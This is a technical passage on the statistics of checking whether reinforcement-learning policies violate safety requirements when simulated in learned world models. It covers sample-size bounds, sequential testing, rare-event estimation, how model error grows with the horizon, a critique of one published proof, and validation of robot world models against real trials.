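The paper's headline reduction of up to two orders of magnitude in the number of samples only partly applies to counting violations in whole rollouts. Its samples are observed transitions of an unknown MDP, which it uses to estimate the transition probabilities and then bound the value of a property. Most of the largest savings come from the structure of the MDP. For example, if a state leads to the goal with certainty whatever happens in between, nobody needs to estimate the probabilities in between. With these structural methods included, the number of samples fell by factors of 2 to 134 across nine test problems. Counting violations in whole rollouts benefits from the paper's better interval but not from the structural methods, because the count already ignores individual transitions.

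Several common confidence intervals exceed their stated error rate for some values of p. One is the textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. With zero violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only p = 0. Meggendorfer and colleagues exclude this interval, the uncorrected Wilson interval and the Agresti–Coull interval because they don't guarantee coverage.

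Hoeffding's inequality still has one advantage, because it holds for any values between 0 and 1, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound requires a count. If a check averages graded outputs from a cost head, the user must either convert each rollout to a yes or a no, or use Hoeffding's inequality.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes rollouts when the result is clear early. If the first 30 rollouts contain 10 violations, the policy will not meet a threshold of 0.01, and the hundreds of remaining rollouts are unnecessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, provides a rule for stopping early with controlled error rates. Younes and Simmons applied it to probabilistic model checking in 2002.

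The user chooses two values of p, one unacceptable and one clearly good, such as 0.01 and 0.001. After every rollout the test updates R, the probability of the results so far if p were 0.001 divided by their probability if p were 0.01. R starts at 1. A clean rollout multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a violation multiplies it by 0.1. The test accepts the policy once R reaches 100 and rejects it once R falls to 1/100.

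With no violations, the test accepts the policy after 509 rollouts. Each violation adds about 254 to the number of clean rollouts needed. A policy with p = 0.1 usually fails at its third violation, after about 30 rollouts on average, while a policy with p = 0.001 needs about 670. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates of 1% always needs 1,157 rollouts and accepts a policy with at most four violations. Sequential testing saves the fewest rollouts when p lies between the two named values. Around p = 0.004, R tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test takes well over 1,000 rollouts on average.

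The user can check R after every rollout without invalidating the test. If p is 0.01, each rollout multiplies R by an average of 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so R behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. If p is above 0.01, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is smaller.

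A fixed-size test has no such protection. Suppose a user draws 459 rollouts and finds one violation, which fails the zero-violation rule. The user then extends the sample to 662, where one violation is allowed, and finds no more. Each test on its own wrongly passes a policy just above the threshold about 1% of the time, but the two together do so about 1.6% of the time. With unlimited looks, the chance of eventually passing such a policy approaches 1. Testing many policies has a similar effect. If 20 saved versions of a network are all slightly too risky, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks or candidates in advance and divide δ by that number.

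Early stopping is always harmless when the remaining rollouts can't change the verdict. A test that allows five violations can end at the sixth.

### Rare violations

The zero-violation rule needs about 4.6/θ rollouts at 99% confidence, which becomes a burden when θ is very small. This can easily happen when the risk limit for a whole episode is divided equally among its steps, a simple method that Goodall and Belardinelli describe. For a limit of 0.01 and 27,000 steps, each check would have θ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and need about 12.4 million rollouts without a violation. Estimating a rare probability takes more rollouts than bounding it. Measuring a p of one in a million to within 10%, at 99% confidence, takes about 660 million.

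Importance sampling makes violations more common in the simulation and corrects for the change afterwards. The user simulates an altered model Q in place of the learned model P̂. Each rollout with a violation then counts not as 1 but as the weight

W = Π_t P̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / Q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

and the average of these weights over all m rollouts, with clean ones counting as 0, has expected value p. This requires that Q can produce every violating run that P̂ can.

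Suppose a violation occurs only if the game repeats the previous action at ten particular steps, each time with probability 1/4. Then p = 0.25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and 1,000 ordinary rollouts would almost certainly contain no violation. If Q raises the repeat probability to 0.9, about 35% of rollouts contain a violation, and each of these gets the weight (0.25/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimate is typically within about 4% of the true value.

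In practice, the weights differ between rollouts, and a few huge ones can dominate the average. In the DreamerV3 model from the Seaquest experiments, the random part of each latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so the weight of a 50-step rollout is a product of 1,600 ratios. If the ratios vary independently by only 10% each, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 55 in either direction. A poor choice of Q can also make the estimate misleading. For example, the submarine might miss its deadline either through repeated actions or because enemies block its way. If Q makes only the repeats more common, most samples will contain no failures of the second kind, and the estimate will usually be too low, with nothing in the sample to reveal the problem. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies either, because it requires a count and the estimate is now a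 weighted sum.

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and breaks the rare event into stages that are each fairly common. The user defines a series of levels that lead towards a violation, simulates until some rollouts reach the first level, and starts many new rollouts from the states in which they reached it. The user repeats this for each level, and the product of the success fractions estimates p. With six stages of probability 0.1 each, p is one in a million. If the stages behave independently, 6,000 partial rollouts, 1,000 per stage, give a typical error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million rollouts for that precision.

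Learned world models suit splitting because a program can copy the latent state and the automaton state, then continue from there with new random numbers. For the diver rule, the automaton supplies the levels, since a run has to pass through w₂₀ and w₁₀ before a violation. A rule like "never get hit" has no such countdown, so the user would have to invent a measure of danger, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, or perhaps use a learned estimate of future costs. If that measure ignores some route to a violation, splitting can miss violations that occur that way, as importance sampling can.

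### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian check begins with a prior, a probability distribution for what the user believes about p before seeing any rollouts. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, because it makes the update simple. After k violations in m rollouts, the updated distribution is beta with parameters a + k and b + m − k. Its 99% quantile is a value that p stays below with probability 0.99, given the prior and the data. This is closer to what most users want to know than a Clopper–Pearson bound, which limits how often the procedure errs.

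The prior matters most when there are few violations. After 512 clean rollouts, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives a bound of 0.0089, almost the same as the exact method. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and gives about 0.0065. If an earlier version of the policy behaved well, the user might express this as a = 1 and b = 999. The bound then falls to about 0.003, but it was already below 0.005 before the first rollout, so at θ = 0.01 the policy would pass without any simulation. If retraining has made the policy worse, this prior hides the change that the check should detect.

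Meggendorfer and colleagues leave Bayesian intervals out of their comparison because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov systems in general, though they accept such methods where a prior is known. Bayesian updating is convenient in practice because the posterior distribution after m rollouts doesn't depend on why the user stopped at m. But a user who keeps sampling until the bound drops below θ can still pass bad policies more than 1% of the time, so guaranteeing a fixed error rate requires a sequential test or a sample size chosen in advance.

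## How errors in the learned model grow with the horizon

More rollouts bring the observed fraction closer to the model's p_H, but the user wants to know the true p_H. These two probabilities differ by at most Hα, where α is the largest error the model makes in a single step.

### From one step to H steps

Let P(· | s, a) be the true distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and let P̂(· | s, a) be the learned one. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and α is the largest such distance over all states and actions. In Racetrack, the car ignores the chosen action with probability 0.2. A model that learns 0.21 instead is off by 0.01 on each of two outcomes, so its total variation distance is 0.01.

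The overlap of the two distributions is one minus this distance. It equals the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state, summed over all next states, which in the example is 0.79 + 0.20 = 0.99. The proof uses the overlap to run the true environment and the model side by side with as much shared randomness as possible, a technique called coupling.

1. Both runs start in the same product state.
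2. As long as they are in the same product state, one draw from the policy supplies the action for both.
3. With probability equal to the overlap, which is at least 1 − α, one draw also supplies the next state for both. Otherwise the true run draws from the part of P that exceeds the overlap, and the simulated run from the part of P̂ that exceeds it. Each run, looked at alone, still follows its own distribution exactly.
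4. If the next states agree, so do their labels, and the deterministic automaton moves to the same state in both runs.
5. The runs therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − α)^H.
6. Two runs that stay together either both break the requirement or both keep it. The two violation probabilities can differ only by the chance that the runs separate.

This gives

|p_H − the model's p_H| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^H ≤ Hα.

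The second inequality holds because the chance of separating at some step is at most the sum of the chances for each step. With α = 0.001, the two bounds are 0.0296 and 0.03 at H = 30, so the simpler one is almost as tight. At H = 1,000 they are 0.63 and 1, both too large to be useful in practice.

The automaton adds no error, however many states it has. The policy adds none either, if the same policy acts in both runs.

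The result is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 to bound the error in a policy's expected reward when the transition probabilities are only approximately known. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. The growth is quadratic because reward errors add up over the rollout. After t steps the state distribution can be off by tα, so the expected reward at that step can be off by the same amount, and the sum over H steps is about H²α/2. The bound for violation probabilities grows only linearly with H, because each rollout counts as at most one violation.

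*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightens the lemma by tracking the overlap between the true and simulated state distributions, as the coupling does. It shows that at least a fraction 1 − α of this overlap remains after each step. (The paper's ε_T is the full summed difference, or 2α.) Older proofs add the full error again at every step, as if the model could misplace the same probability repeatedly, so their bound can exceed the largest possible error.

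### A chain that reaches the bound

The error can equal the bound in an environment with two states, *ok* and *violation*. The real environment always moves from *ok* back to *ok*, so its p_H is 0 for every horizon. The learned model moves from *ok* to *violation* with probability α at each step, so its one-step error is α and its p_H is 1 − (1 − α)^H, which is the bound. Lobel and Parr use the same construction to show that their result is tight. Any smaller bound therefore has to use more information about the model than α.

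In this version the check is too strict, because the model has failures that the environment does not. If the two systems are swapped, the environment fails with probability α per step and the model never fails. This case is dangerous because no rollout in the model would show a failure, however many were run.

Researchers in formal verification have studied the same question as a comparison between two Markov chains. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) derives a tight upper bound on how far apart the label sequences of two approximately equivalent states can be. It also shows that under another definition of approximate equivalence from the literature, the error in a reachability probability can go to 1 within two steps, however small the permitted difference. Reporting the largest error in any single table entry could mislead in a similar way. If a state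 has 100 successors and each probability is off by 0.001, the largest entry error is 0.001 but the total variation distance is 0.05.

### Testing the constant in Proposition 3

Proposition 3 of *RECREG* covers checks in a learned tabular model. Goodall and Belardinelli choose a tolerance ε′ for the total error and require α ≤ ε′/H. They then conclude in the proof that the model error is at most ε′/2, its half of the tolerance.

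The two-state chain can test this. Take H = 30 and ε′ = 0.01, so that α = 0.01/30. One line of Python gives the model's p_H:

```
1 - (1 - 0.01/30)**30     # 0.00995
```

The true p_H is 0, so the model error is 0.00995, while the proof promises at most 0.005.

Two errors in the proof cause the difference. The first is replacing the probability of a violation by step H with the average of that probability over steps 1 to H. In the two-state chain, the probability at step 30 is 0.00995, but the average over steps 1 to 30 is only 0.00515. The second is using a bound on the total variation distance where the full sum belongs. That distance already includes a factor of one half, so the proof halves the sum twice. Without the second error, the proof would have reached the correct value, ε′, but still through the invalid average.

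The proposition still holds for exact model checking, because there is no sampling error and the acceptance test subtracts all of ε′ from the threshold, which covers the model error of 0.00995. In statistical checking, the model and sampling errors together can reach about 1.5ε′, and the guarantee can fail. Suppose θ = 0.02, ε′ = 0.01 and H = 30, and the probability of failure per step is 0.0006735 in the environment and 0.0003402 in the model, a difference within the permitted α. The true p_H is then 0.02001, just over the threshold, and the model's is 0.01016. The test accepts if at most 1% of the rollouts contain a violation. With the prescribed sample of about 106,000 rollouts, that happens about 30% of the time, although the proposition's limit is 1%.

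The remedy is to halve α, to ε′/(2H).

Goodall and Belardinelli's proof of Theorem 2, in the appendix of their 2023 paper, contains the same two steps. Their experiments use a tolerance of 0.09 and a horizon of 30, for which the theorem permits α = 0.003. The proof limits the model error to 0.045, but the error in the two-state chain is 0.086. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a version for continuous states. It still takes the average but handles the factor of one half correctly. Its condition on the model implies a one-step error of at most ε/(2H), where ε is the total tolerance, so its final bound of ε/2 is correct.

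### The acceptance rule

The two kinds of error combine by addition. Except with probability δ, the model's p_H is at most p_up, the upper bound from the rollouts, and the true p_H is at most Hα higher. The user should therefore accept the policy only if

p_up + Hα ≤ θ.

If α is itself a statistical estimate, its failure probability adds to δ. For a fixed model, the user counts α's failure probability only once, however many checks follow, whereas each check adds a new chance of sampling error.

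The acceptance limit in the 2023 experiments left a margin of about 0.075 below the threshold for model error, so at H = 30 that check is sound if α is at most about 0.0025. With the 2026 threshold of 0.01, even 512 clean rollouts leave a margin of only about 0.001, and α would have to be below 0.000035 at the same horizon. Separate tests on real transitions are needed to determine whether a model meets such a limit. The rule also limits the horizon for a given α.

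The rule allows θ to be split unevenly between the two errors. The table shows three splits for θ = δ = 0.01 and H = 30, assuming that no rollout contains a violation. The last column uses a result from the next few paragraphs, that the data needed for a tabular model grows as 1/α².

| Share of θ for Hα | Largest α allowed | Clean rollouts needed | Relative amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
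| 0.001 | 0.000033 | 510 | 81 |
| 0.005 | 0.000167 | 919 | 3.2 |
| 0.009 | 0.000300 | 4,603 | 1 |

The split in the last row requires five times as many rollouts as the even split, but less than a third as much data. Simulated steps usually require far fewer resources than real ones, so most of the threshold should go to model error.

### How much data a table needs

For a table of visit frequencies, one can calculate how many visits guarantee a given α. The total variation distance between P and P̂ equals the largest difference P̂(B) − P(B) over all sets B of next states. For one fixed set and n independent visits to the pair (s, a), Hoeffding's inequality gives

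Pr(P̂(B) − P(B) ≥ α) ≤ exp(−2nα²).

With |S| states there are 2^|S| − 2 sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the full one. Adding up the failure probabilities over all these sets and over all |S||A| state-action pairs, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives

n ≥ ln(|S||A|(2^|S| − 2)/δ) / (2α²).

If α is a tolerance τ divided by H, this becomes

n ≥ H² · ln(|S||A|(2^|S| − 2)/δ) / (2τ²).

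The number of visits needed per pair therefore grows with the square of the horizon. Doubling H halves the error allowed at each step, and halving the error of an estimated frequency takes four times the data.

For a small environment with 20 states and 2 actions, if H = 5 and τ = δ = 0.01, the permitted α is 0.002. The logarithm is about 22.2, and the formula gives about 2.8 million visits to each of the 40 state-action pairs. At H = 10 it gives 11.1 million, and at H = 30 almost 100 million. These figures allocate the whole tolerance to model error. Reserving half of it for sampling, as in Proposition 3, quadruples them.

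The size of the state space matters less in this example. If the user knows that each pair has at most four possible successors, 2^|S| becomes 2⁴, and the requirement at H = 5 falls only from 2.8 million to 1.4 million. The reduction is much larger for a table with thousands of states, because the logarithm of 2^|S| grows in proportion to |S|.

The visit count in *RECREG* has the same form, but the explicit figure in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof is four times too high. It has 2/α² where 1/(2α²) is enough, apparently because the inequality behind it applies to the full summed difference rather than half of it. Coincidentally, four times the visits halve the guaranteed α, which is exactly the correction that Proposition 3 needs, so a user who follows the explicit count still gets a valid guarantee. Their 2023 paper used a cruder argument, which estimates every transition probability to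 within α/|S|. For the 20-state example at H = 5, this requires about 900 million visits per pair. Goodall and Belardinelli call the dependence on |S| unwieldy and suggest replacing |S| with the number of possible successors.

For a single policy from a single starting state, a worst-case guarantee through a learned model takes far more data than testing the policy directly in the real environment. Even by the better count, the 20-state example needs at least 111 million recorded transitions at H = 5. Estimating the same policy's p_H to within 0.01 from real runs takes the 26,492 runs calculated earlier, or about 132,000 transitions. The learned table's guarantee does cover every policy and every starting state at once. The table can also be useful when a real violation is too serious to risk, although collecting the data may cause violations too.

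### Continuous states

Total variation distance does not distinguish small prediction errors from large ones in deterministic models with continuous states. If a robot moves to position 3.000 and the model predicts 3.001, the two distributions are single points with no overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the model had predicted 50. Almost any learned model of this kind has α = 1, so the bound on the model error is also 1.

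Random noise helps because it spreads out both distributions until they overlap. Goodall and Belardinelli state their 2024 condition in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the learned probability density. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of at most ε²/(2H²) gives α ≤ ε/(2H). For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With ε = 0.09 and H = 30, the model's predicted mean must therefore be within 0.003σ of the true mean. This allowed error shrinks as the environment becomes less noisy, and without noise only a perfect model meets the condition.

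DreamerV3's training reduces a KL divergence between latent states, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that under suitable assumptions this divergence bounds the divergence between the underlying states. This supports the general approach but doesn't show that the error is small enough. Training reduces the average divergence over recorded data, while the bound uses the maximum over all states. DreamerV3 also stops penalising the divergence once it is below 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), whereas the condition above requires 0.0000045 nats.

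For deterministic or nearly deterministic systems, it makes more sense to measure how far the prediction is from the truth. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For two single points, it is the distance between them. Let w be the model's largest one-step error in Wasserstein distance.

The second ingredient is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast neighbouring states drift apart. Two runs of the system, with the policy choosing the actions, that are a distance d apart must be at most L·d apart one step later. If d_k is the distance between the true and the simulated run after k steps, then

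d_{k+1} ≤ L·d_k + w, with d₀ = 0,

because the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L and the model adds a new error of at most w. Unrolling this gives w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)), or

d_H ≤ w · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

for L ≠ 1, and H·w for L = 1. For random dynamics the same formula bounds the expected distance between suitably coupled runs. Lobel and Parr mention that Asadi and colleagues obtained a similar sum of compounding errors for Lipschitz models in 2018. The growth factor depends heavily on L:

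| L | H = 15 | H = 30 | H = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 32 | 164 | 3,035 |

In a deterministic system, the user can convert a bound on distance into a violation probability with a safety margin. If the model's one-step error is 1 mm and L = 1.1, the real robot is within 16.4 cm of its simulated position after 30 steps. A rollout that stays further than that from every obstacle proves that the real robot avoids them too. At 60 steps the margin would be about 3 metres. Rules with several labels need a margin for each label, applied in the unfavourable direction. For example, the simulated submarine would count as having surfaced only if it rose above the surface line by more than the margin.

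With random dynamics, the conversion needs a larger allowance for error. By Markov's inequality, the chance that two runs are more than r apart at step k is at most their expected distance divided by r, and the user has to add these bounds over all the steps. For L = 1.1 and H = 30, the total is about 1,509·w/r. Even with a one-step error w of a thousandth of a millimetre and a margin r of 10 cm, this accounts for 0.015 of the threshold.

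The constant L must also exist, and no moderate L describes a system in which two almost identical runs can be far apart one step later. A policy that picks from discrete actions can cause this by steering left in one state and right in a nearly identical one.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The coupling argument counts every separation as a disagreement about whether the requirement holds, but in practice many model errors never affect the requirement. If a model of Seaquest predicts the score display badly and everything else perfectly, α may be close to 1 while the model's p_H is exactly right. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly note that the error may only need to be small in the part of the state space that matters for safety.

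Errors can also cancel. Suppose a policy has a true violation probability of 0.001 per step and alternates between two kinds of state. The model's probability is 0.0015 in the first kind and 0.0005 in the second, so α = 0.0005 and the bound at H = 30 is 0.015. The actual difference in p_H is about 0.000004. Random errors in a table of visit frequencies tend to cancel in this way because the errors for different state-action pairs are independent.

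A policy has a similar effect if it steers the robot back towards the same path from wherever the robot is. L is then below 1, and old errors shrink as new ones arrive. In the table above, the factor for L = 0.9 never exceeds 10, however long the horizon.

The bound can be tightened without assuming that errors cancel, because the proof still holds if each state-action pair has its own error α(s, a). The chance of separation is then at most the expected sum of these errors along a rollout in the learned model. Suppose the policy takes 99% of its steps in well-known states with an error of 0.0001 and 1% in poorly known ones with an error of 0.05. At H = 30, the uniform bound is 1.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, while the averaged bound is 0.018. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019)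 likewise lets the width of the confidence interval vary between learned transitions. For requirements without a time limit, this and other changes reduced the running time to minutes, whereas an earlier method with guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on a system with a handful of states.

The model's error has to be averaged over the states the checked policy visits. A low average error on the recorded data is not enough if an older policy collected that data. For this case, the survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a version of the simulation lemma with an extra term for the difference between the two policies.

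The error bound is also smaller when runs end early. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves a bound that multiplies the one-step error α by the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, up to the horizon H. In Frozen Lake, a run ends once the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. If that takes 12 steps on average, the model error is at most 12α, even if H is 100.

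Cancellation is least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. A neural network tends to make the same mistake in similar states, so its errors can add up over a rollout. Rare violations are a particular problem because the data may not contain any. If an action causes a violation once in 2,000 tries, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 recorded tries contain none, and the table then gives the violation a probability of zero. A policy that takes this action at every step has a true p_H of about 0.015 at H = 30, while the model's p_H is 0. This is the dangerous version of the two-state chain, for which the worst-case bound is exact.

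## Testing the learned model before relying on it

The bound Hα on the model error is useful only if α is known, and there is no general way to obtain α for a neural world model. In a tabular model, visit counts can bound the error in every row. But a network that reads 64 × 64 images has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and without further assumptions, a small error on one input doesn't bound the error on another.

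The model's error is hard to measure even at a single state. The same image or latent state hardly ever occurs twice, so the data usually contain only one successor for it, which is very little evidence about a distribution. The average training loss doesn't isolate the error either, because it combines the environment's own randomness with the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. A perfect model of a noisy game can therefore have the same loss as a poor model of a deterministic one. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, note that errors defined over the whole state space are often infeasible to measure, so they average the error over the states that one policy visits.

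The average one-step error is only useful if it is measured on data from the policy being checked. Suppose the old policy took some action on one step in 1,000, and the model is completely wrong about that action and perfect otherwise. The average one-step error on the old data is 0.001, which seems to limit the model error to 0.03 at H = 30. If the retrained policy takes that action at every step, the model may be wrong about every run. Testing on held-out transitions from the old policy won't reveal this, because the action is just as rare there.

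Averaging over the states that the checked policy visits avoids this problem, but it requires new real runs under that policy. A user who has those runs can skip α and compare violations directly.

### Comparing predicted with observed violations

A validation of this kind could go as follows.

1. Freeze the policy and the world model. Run new episodes in the real environment, and keep them out of all training.
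2. Choose one random starting point in each episode. Using many overlapping stretches of one episode would give more data, but the outcomes would not be independent.
3. Record whether the policy breaks the requirement within 10, 30 and 50 steps of that point. One run to the longest horizon supplies all three answers.
4. Give the world model the same history up to the starting point, set the automaton to its true state, and run several hundred rollouts to the same horizons.
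5. Average the predictions and the real outcomes over all episodes, and put a confidence interval on each.
6. Repeat the comparison within groups of starting situations, such as "diver aboard" and "no diver aboard". Define the groups before looking at the results.

The table shows an invented result for 1,000 episodes and the rule "never get hit".

| Horizon | Average prediction | Real runs with a violation | 95% interval for the true frequency |
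|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 8 | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 21 | 1.3% to 3.2% |

With 500 rollouts from each starting point, the sampling error in the predictions is only about 0.03 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real runs. At H = 50 the prediction lies below the interval, so the model clearly underestimates the frequency of violations. The gap appears between steps 31 and 50, where the model predicts about 2 new violations per 1,000 runs and the real runs contain 13. At H = 30 the prediction agrees with the real runs, but this is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the true frequency could still be more than double the prediction.

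Splitting by starting situation matters because errors in different situations can cancel. Suppose half of the starting points have a diver aboard. The model predicts violations in 1% of runs with a diver and 3% of the others, while the true figures are 4% and 0%. Both averages are 2%, but the model underestimates the risk with a diver aboard by a factor of four. The groups have to be large enough to show such a difference, since 50 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation probability of 5.8%.

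The intervals also have to share δ, and four groups with three horizons already require twelve intervals. If the developers improve the model after it fails validation, the new model needs to be validated on new episodes, because they have already seen the old ones.

### The circularity, and a partial way out

An obvious objection is that validation can make the model redundant. Confirming that the model's p_H is within 0.01 of the true one requires estimating the true one to within 0.01. Even if the model's p_H is known exactly, this takes the same 26,492 real episodes as checking the policy without a model, and those episodes already give the user the answer.

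The objection is nearly right for one policy and one distribution of starting states, but pairing each real run with a simulated one can reduce the number of real runs needed.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot policies. In the terms used here, let Y_i be 1 if real run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and let f_i be the model's prediction for the same starting state. With n paired runs and N further predictions, the estimate is

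(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i) + (1/N) Σ f_j.

The first term measures the model's bias and removes it, so the confidence interval is valid however bad the model is. When N is large, the remaining uncertainty comes from the variation in Y − f. Pairing therefore needs fewer real runs only if Y − f varies less than Y, which requires the model to predict which individual runs will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a physics simulator, not a learned world model. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, their interval for one policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for this policy. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared.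 Extra simulation couldn't make up for the low correlation. In a test with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

Violation checks are an unfavourable case for pairing. If every starting state has a true risk of 1%, even a perfect model always predicts 0.01, and which runs fail is a matter of chance. The difference between outcome and prediction, Y − f, varies exactly as much as the outcome Y, so pairing does not reduce the number of real runs needed. If instead 2% of starting states have a risk of one half and the rest have none, the overall risk is still 1%, but pairing with a perfect model halves the number of real runs.

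### Where a learned model still pays

Real runs become impractical when the user wants to test many starting states. Applying the zero-violation rule to 1,000 starting states would take 459,000 real runs, and a physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same state 459 times. A world model can start from any state it can represent. The user validates it on a sample of starting states and assumes that its error is similar in the others. This assumption is unproven, but the comparison by group can strengthen or weaken it.

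Estimating p_H to within 0.01 for each of 20 candidate policies takes about 530,000 real episodes in total. If the learned model ranks the policies correctly, the user can test only the best one in the real environment, and the result of that test doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

Researchers can also use a model to test actions that would be too dangerous in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes tests of robot policies inside a video model fine-tuned on robot data. The team used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a workspace, then let the policy act in the generated video. The simulated robot touched a human hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt both scenes with props and saw the same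 behaviour on the real robot. This use doesn't require accurate probabilities, since a real test can confirm each suspected failure. But a model that shows no failures provides much weaker evidence, because it may be unable to generate them.

### How well world models have predicted real performance

Most of the evidence comes from robot manipulation, where real trials are slow and video models have recently become good enough to replace some of them. The studies measure task success rather than violations of a temporal-logic rule. They usually report the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures ranking errors. To compute MMRV, one finds the largest real performance gap between each policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. An MMRV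 of zero means the ranking is correct.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early study, used a vision-language model to judge the generated videos. The world model preserved the relative ranking of the policies, although realistic interaction with objects remained difficult. The DeepMind team compared its model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, and also found that the model ranked the policies accurately. When the team changed backgrounds and objects for its best policy, the correlation between predictions and real results across the types of change was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06.

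Most later results are in the same range or better. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies over 90 matched sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002.

These correlations are impressive for choosing between policies, but they do not show that the predicted rates are correct. If a model predicts half the true failure rate for every policy, its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, yet a check that relies on them would pass policies with up to twice the permitted risk. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists a policy's "risk profile" among the things an evaluator should preserve, but its key measure of agreement is also a correlation.

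The errors in the predicted rates are large for a safety check, and they go in both directions. The DeepMind model predicted lower success rates than the real ones. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces one such bias to the baseline model generating successful completions after failed grasps. An improved model cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That is still about seven times a threshold of 0.01, and the model was compared with a conventional simulator, which is easier to match than a real robot.

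The real samples are also too small to reveal much about rare failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* uses five real runs per task and policy, and five successes are compatible with a failure probability of 45%. Even 90 successes out of 90 would only put it below 3.3%. High correlations are also easier to obtain when the policies differ widely. When the DeepMind team introduced unfamiliar objects, all the policies had low success rates and were harder to tell apart. Candidates for a safety check may be similarly close, with violation rates all near zero.

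High accuracy on given action sequences doesn't establish that a model is accurate in a closed loop, where the policy chooses each action from a simulated state. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue* both feed the model a given sequence of actions, so the policy never reacts to the generated images. A statistical check uses the closed loop, where a small error in a simulated state can lead to a different action and then to a larger error.

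The model's training and sampling settings can also change the result. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models on 17 tasks. When the models used only two sampling steps to generate images, those trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision on the physical state raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89, but the gain ranged from large on two tasks to minimal on a Rubik's Cube task. The user should therefore validate the model with the same settings and task as the final check.

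### Methods that supply an error bound

Some learned models also provide an estimate of their own error. A Gaussian process, for example, predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with a variance that grows where data are sparse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this distribution to check whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the neural policy's next action. Without using rollouts, the method computes a mean and a covariance for the state at each of the following N steps and draws an ellipsoid around each mean. The action passes if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup controller.

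Its guarantee requires the user to already have a linear backup controller and the set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. The true dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, with bounded disturbances and known sensor noise. The Gaussian process must also be well calibrated, meaning that its prediction error stays below a fixed multiple of its predicted variance with probability at least 1 − δ. In the experiments, some violations occurred early in training, before this last condition held.

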